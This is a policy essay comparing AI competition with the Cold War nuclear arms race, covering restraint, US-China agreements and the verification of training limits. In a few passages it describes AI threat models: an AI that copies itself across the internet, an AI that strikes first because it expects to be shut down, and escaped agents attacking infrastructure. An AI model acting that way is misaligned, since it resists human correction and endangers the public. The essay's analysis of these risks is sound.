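Wallace's test, however, is poor at detecting an AI race. Doubling the $5 billion in a year would have raised the whole defence budget by only 0.7 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in training AI had doubled every year for nearly a decade, but companies supplied most of the money and did not spend it on weapons. Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, but he still fears that armed forces will cut corners on testing. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

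AI's civilian uses affect restraint more than what the race is called. A country that gives up hydrogen bombs loses a weapon, but one that gives up superintelligence also loses whatever medicines and economic growth it would have brought. In the games described earlier, this lowers the payoff from stopping together (R) relative to every outcome in which somebody builds the technology. If the civilian gains are large enough, both countries prefer a race to a halt, and the game is deadlock. But civilian uses also reduce the loss from coming second. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, writes that no single country can monopolise a general-purpose technology, so the loser could buy or copy much of it.

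Klyman and Piliero (2024) see another obstacle in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium, so the United States can help other countries with nuclear energy if they agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI, because a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is blurrier than they suggest, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Governments might also still draw a line in AI by level of ability. An agreement that ruled out only superintelligence would leave both countries free to use the AI they already have, so AI's general usefulness is a much weaker objection to it than to a halt on all progress.

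### Companies and smaller developers

Governments built the first atomic bombs in secret, but in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to impose it on firms that stood to lose a lot of money. But companies sell products, and their researchers publish papers and change jobs, so rival countries learn a good deal about each other's progress. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

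Leads are also shorter in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with spies inside the American programme. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released o1, although OpenAI had revealed little about its methods. The release of o1 showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Short leads reduce what a country gains by racing, but they also leave the leader little time to slow down for safety. Hatz cites a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from the leaks at Los Alamos that developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind.

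Britain, France and China also built nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* notes that the two superpowers still dominated the world. A few hundred French warheads could not undermine a treaty between countries with tens of thousands. The United States and China similarly control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Klyman and Piliero, so a treaty between them could cover most advanced AI development for now.

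A small AI project could do more harm to an agreement between two countries than a small nuclear arsenal could, because one uncontrollable system might ruin everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten projects could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The agreement would therefore have to include more countries as the technology became cheaper.

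### Launchers, data centres and chips

Satellites dispelled fears of a missile gap, but they could not do the same for fears of an AI gap. Scharre told Rodriguez that rivals may have no way of knowing whose drone-swarming software is better except by fighting.

Satellites could count silos and submarines but not warheads, and the superpowers limited launchers partly because each could see the other's. Data centres are the nearest equivalent to launchers, so the analogy works better for the computing power behind AI than for what AI can do. But computing power may become a less useful measure as algorithms improve, because the same data centre can then produce a more capable model. Silo counts similarly became a poor guide to a country's strength once engineers could put ten warheads on one missile.

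Governments that cannot count what their rivals have may become alarmed by bad intelligence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from clues such as the stockpiling of blood. Scharre says the KGB rewarded its agents for sending in reports, so they filled the system with worthless data. A government that rewards its spies for finding signs of a secret superintelligence project could get similarly worthless reports.

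Advanced chips resemble fissile material because few places can make them and nobody can build a leading model without them. Chips are harder to hide in useful quantities than fissile material, since a bomb needs only kilograms of plutonium while a leading model needs many thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity. But Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, note that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. A thief can also copy a trained model, which nobody can do with uranium. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chip controls could therefore support an agreement for some years, but not permanently.

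The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, as the Soviet Union did, while Americans obey the rules. The Soviet record supports this only in part. Moscow violated the biological weapons treaty on a large scale, and that treaty had no inspectors, but the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere held because any breach would have been obvious. This is a good reason to reject agreements that nobody can check, but not all agreements.

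### Danger from development

A warhead is dangerous mainly if somebody launches it, so the superpowers could build far too many without disaster and dismantle them later. Superintelligence could cause a disaster during development, even if the country building it had no intention of using it against anyone. Each country therefore has a selfish reason for restraint that it did not have with warheads. But governments would have to reach an agreement before the dangerous system exists, and they may be too slow. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Hiroshima had already shown everybody the danger when those 25 years began, whereas no AI accident has yet killed people on that scale.

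Deterrence also requires an opponent who can be threatened. Soviet leaders had cities to lose and could negotiate, but an AI that had copied itself across the internet would have no comparable target. The Modern War Institute essay observes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI, in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each has a reason to strike first. Neither Washington nor Beijing could count on deterring such a system, so they share an interest in not building it.

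*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear war. It instead compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests far from the explosions. It predicts that AI will do harm through similar chains of disruption, such as disinformation that weakens democracy, and warns against the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. That warning applies to leaders who equate second place with total defeat. But AI may do sudden harm as well as gradual harm, since the swarm of hijacking agents that Amodei fears would not take decades to do its damage.

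### Stalemate or victory

More warheads did little for a superpower that could already retaliate. A Lowy Institute article on whether AI development is a race notes that being first to the atomic bomb mattered greatly in the Second World War, but it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War. Klyman and Piliero think that AI's advantages, unlike those of nuclear weapons, do not level off. If they are right, a country would never have enough AI to feel safe, and two equal rivals would both be tempted to seek a small lead.

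But an advantage can keep growing without becoming permanent. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line, so a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They concede that leaders have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than software. They also accept that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent one. I put less weight on that expectation than on their evidence about copying, because they wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described.

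### The Anglo-German naval race

*Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (Bellin, 2023) compares today's rivalry with the one between Britain and Germany before 1914. Both involve a rising power that feels hemmed in, an established power reluctant to adapt, and a small state whose fate could lead to war. *AI Race* (Prasad and Welch) calls the naval contest an "indefinite" race because either country could always build another ship and the aim was to stay ahead throughout.

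That race also shows how a leader can damage its own lead. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*, Britain designed HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, to make every enemy battleship obsolete. But the ship also made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, so Germany could compete from a more equal start. OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect by opening a new line of research that DeepSeek could quickly join.

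Prasad and Welch conclude that America must never fall behind, because China might attack Taiwan if it gained an advantage that it did not expect to last. But one of their own examples, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, suggests that staying ahead would not guarantee peace. Japan attacked partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse, and Chinese leaders who saw the American lead widening might reason the same way.

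The history is also less settled than these comparisons suggest. LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry?* warns that the familiar story goes back to books that Arthur Marder published in 1940 and 1961. The naval race is a fair model of military competition without a decisive lead, but its biggest flaw as an analogy for AI is that battleships could not escape human control. The risk of losing control of AI is the main reason for two hostile countries to stop together.

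### Electricity and the spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the usual theory that technology makes a country powerful when it dominates a few new industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he uses past industrial revolutions and statistics to argue that power goes to the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* describes this as a marathon instead of a sprint. Training large numbers of engineers may therefore matter more than inventing the best model. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

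If Ding is right, a lead of six to nine months matters little, and a country would lose little by pacing as long as it kept putting its existing AI to use. Scharre's figures on the industrial revolution illustrate the timescale. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Falling behind for two generations could be disastrous, but an economy that doubles in sixty years grows by only about 1.2 percent a year, so a one-year delay would have lowered its output by roughly that much.

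Unlike electricity, however, AI contributes to research on its own successors. It might also spread faster, because electricity needed new wiring and redesigned factories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that comparisons with ordinary technologies understate the danger to national security. Ding's account is about economic power, so it cannot rule out a sudden military advantage, and it does not address loss of control. It is most useful against the claim that a country a few months behind in AI has already lost.

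### Which lessons transfer

The Modern War Institute essay describes nuclear deterrence theory as the richest body of thought on mutual vulnerability and escalation, and recommends reading it with discernment. A paper on OpenAI's website suggests the early Cold War may be the closest parallel to AI, because several powerful technologies arrived at once.

Lessons about distrust transfer most easily because they depend on how governments behave rather than what they build. A treaty that froze America's lead in AI would probably draw the same objection from China that the Baruch Plan drew from the Soviet Union. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

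Rules of conduct can also carry over if both countries benefit from them while competing. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required the American and Soviet navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice before large training runs. They also note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods might be harder. In a study that Hatz reviews, Ding found that cooperation on more complex nuclear safety technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

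Cold War arms control's limits on visible hardware are a good model for AI as long as the most capable systems need large data centres. The nuclear stalemate is a good model only if neither country can use a lead in AI to disarm the other and both keep control of what they build.

The superpowers' practice of racing first and negotiating later does not transfer to a technology that could escape during development. It was risky even with nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, but he thought a real one would involve far more missiles and guessed, correctly, that the alarm was false. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments now behave as if deterrence will work forever because it has worked so far. One Cold War that ended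 without a nuclear exchange is weak evidence that such races usually end safely.

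## Unilateral, conditional and agreed restraint in AI

The superpowers agreed to most of their arms limits when the weapons were already in service. AI companies and governments are trying to start earlier. Their attempts at restraint can range from a short delay to a full halt, and differ mainly in how much they require from a rival. In *unilateral* restraint, one side slows down whatever the others do. In *conditional* restraint, the two sides sign nothing, and each slows down as long as it sees the other doing the same. In *agreed* restraint, the rivals accept common terms and usually help verify compliance.

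### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

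The AI Futures Project thinks the six-week delay will hardly slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep improving their methods and start the next model from a better position.

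Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses any frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects more from this than from Anthropic's delay of pretraining, because the wait applies again to every new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining once. If the policy stayed in place while AI took over AI research, he estimates, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

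Days of delay are also a poor measure of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If tighter security stops somebody from stealing the finished model, it protects a lead of several months, which Lifland's figure does not include.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Employees are a safeguard only if the announcement was specific enough for them to know when the company had broken it.

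A third reader, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if it gets there first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall chance is 70 percent, and the company would lower it to 60 by stopping. But the same figures can support a delay. If six weeks cut the company's chance of being first from 50 to 45 percent, the delay would be worthwhile if the extra work raised the chance of a good outcome when the company is first from 80 percent to a little over 82. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumed 20-point gap between the company and its rival, since every developer can believe that it is the careful one.

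### Whose pause matters

A pause by the leading company can delay the frontier only for as long as its lead lasts. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six, the second company catches up after two months and keeps going. A pause by a company that is behind does not delay the frontier at all, because the leader would have set the pace anyway. This is the usual reason for dismissing calls for a company in third or fourth place to stop.

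The argument is right about speed but leaves out two other effects. In the earlier example of ten projects that each had a 5 percent chance of losing control, the overall risk would fall from 40 to 37 percent if any one of them withdrew. A laggard can also make it safer for the leader to slow down by pausing itself. A Chinese pause, for example, would relax the limit that Amodei sets on American restraint.

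Companies can also influence each other by example. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks setting an example works best for the leading company, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence to draw them into a race for better safety. Since Amodei accepts that a company in second place could also set an example to some extent, the benefits of doing so are a weak reason to insist on being first.

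### "I will if you will"

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei indicated that they could slow down if their rivals did. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on pacing. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

Many people would slow down if the others did, but that willingness is not enough to make anyone slow down. If two companies each promise to slow down if the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises, because neither condition has been met. Conditional promises only have an effect if one side moves first or both slow down on an agreed date, and if each side can see whether the other has slowed.

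The September essay partly addresses this. Its first step is for each company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check training methods and safety promises as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry. An evaluator inside two rival companies could tell each that the other had slowed without revealing how.

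The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output, and a joint slowdown could look very much like such an agreement. Sacks's suggestion that the executives simply agree not to build superintelligence could face the same legal obstacle. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, needs a treaty or something close to one.

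A law would remove the need for companies to trust each other. In November Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and control the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its sale. Lifland supports the tests and evaluators but prefers to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Blocking a model once it reaches a dangerous capability requires officials to judge how dangerous it is, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over those judgments.

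Lifland also wants the United States to make a bigger first move, by pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate. American work would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This closely resembles what Warnke proposed for American weapons programmes in 1975. The risk is that long talks use up America's lead. A nine-month lead would shrink to about three months if America paused for six months of fruitless talks while China carried on.

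### Incumbents, China and the president

Karpf asks why anyone should let the company that is winning decide how fast the race goes. When Amodei published the September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly put its potential market at $30 trillion. Amodei's wording partly supports the criticism. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and a slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage also keeps everyone else behind.

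Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on how the rule works. If every company may improve its models by only a limited amount each year, the companies stay in the same order. A rule that applies only to models above a certain level makes the leaders wait while the followers catch up. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the second kind, since it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. Karpf's objection is a good argument against letting the industry regulate itself, but it does not show that the present speed is right. Karpf also thinks that largely unregulated companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

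People who think pacing helps China worry about rules that let followers catch up. Bessent says American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

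Trump has sided with the critics on speed. When he met Xi at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Americans seem closer to Amodei. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

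### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 President Biden and Xi promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control, and in November 2026 Trump and Xi extended that promise to other weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer weighs the evidence for an hour or just presses a button when a machine recommends it.

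The September meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government can tell the other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) announces an "AI Dialogue".

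Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. None of this limits what either country may build. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

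The incident channel may still be useful. If a swarm like OpenAI's escaped agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered it. An early warning from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake, as long as Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning would need evidence, such as technical details that help the victim stop the intrusion.

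A treaty that slows both countries would be much harder to write, because they want different things from it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An equal slowdown would leave it there. If China is nine months behind and both countries halve their speed, it will need eighteen months to reach America's present level. A fixed ceiling on capability would let China catch up, since America would have to stop at the ceiling. China therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling and America an equal slowdown, even if both want to avoid a loss of control.

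Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Trade pressure could in principle work like the added penalty for cheating in the sabotage example, with much less risk of war, and Washington could lift it as soon as China complied. Restricting chip sales may not provide that pressure for long. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

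### Checking limits on AI

An agreement's stability depends on how quickly breaches are detected, because the longer a breach stays hidden, the larger the lead it produces. Josefely separates what a country can find out by itself from what it can learn only with its rival's cooperation. A country can use satellites, spies and sales records by itself, and they work best on big things that are hard to move. To find out what the chips in a building are doing, a monitor needs the owner's help.

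| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip records and location checks** | How many chips a country has and roughly where | What the chips are doing; chips made or smuggled secretly |
| **Satellites and power use** | Where the large data centres are and how busy they are | The purpose of the work; small, scattered sites |
| **Records of training runs** | Whether a declared run went as described | Runs that nobody declared |
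| **Inspectors and embedded evaluators** | Research plans, safety practices and unreleased models | Projects at sites they do not know about |

A trusted computer can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to one country has not ended up in a distant one. The method works only on chips with the right features, and a country that designs its own chips would have to agree to include those features.

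Power meters show whether a data centre is busy, but its chips may be serving customers rather than training a model. Training has also become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its score, much of the computing goes into generating answers, as it does when a model serves customers.

A developer could store snapshots of the model at regular points to show what a training run involved. Inspectors would choose a stretch between two snapshots, repeat it on their own machines and compare the results. Small differences are normal because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the inspectors would have to decide how much difference to allow. The records would also need to account for every hour of every chip, because otherwise the developer could run a second, undeclared project.

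Random inspections can cover many sites with few visits. If inspectors visit a random tenth of the declared data centres each month and always recognise cheating when they see it, a breach at a single site has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of staying hidden for six months. If the breach needs five sites, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Random inspections are therefore much better at catching a project that needs many data centres than one that fits in a single building.

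Visits also expose secrets. An inspector who can examine a model well enough to judge its abilities may learn how to copy it, or see which software flaws it has found. A sealed device that reported only whether a limit had been broken would reveal less. But the inspected country would worry that the device was being used to spy on it, and its rival would worry that the inspected country had tampered with the device, so the two would probably have to design and build it together.

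The hardest gap to close is algorithmic progress, better methods that produce the same abilities with less computing. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third every year, then a year later a country could train an equally capable model in the same time with a third as many chips.

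| Years after the treaty | Chips needed | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10,000 | 13 megawatts |
| **1** | 3,300 | 4.3 megawatts |
| **2** | 1,100 | 1.4 megawatts |
| **3** | 370 | 0.5 megawatts |

After three years, the forbidden model needs less than a twenty-fifth of the original hardware, and its power use would not stand out in an ordinary office building. Both countries could follow the treaty and count chips honestly, and still pass the level of capability that the limit was meant to prevent.

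The two governments could lower the limit every year, but it would soon cover ordinary scientific and commercial work, and inspectors would have to visit thousands of small sites. The governments would also have to agree on how fast methods were improving, which each side's developers have reason to keep secret. Lifland prefers to limit computing for AI research, which would slow the improvement itself, because developers find better methods largely by running experiments. The shrinkage in the table would slow but not stop, because researchers could still have good ideas and test them on a few chips. Monitors would also have to distinguish research from other uses of the same machines. An evaluator who works inside the company and reads its research plans has a fair chance of doing that. American companies have begun to admit such evaluators, but the agreements announced so far between the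 United States and China do not provide for them.
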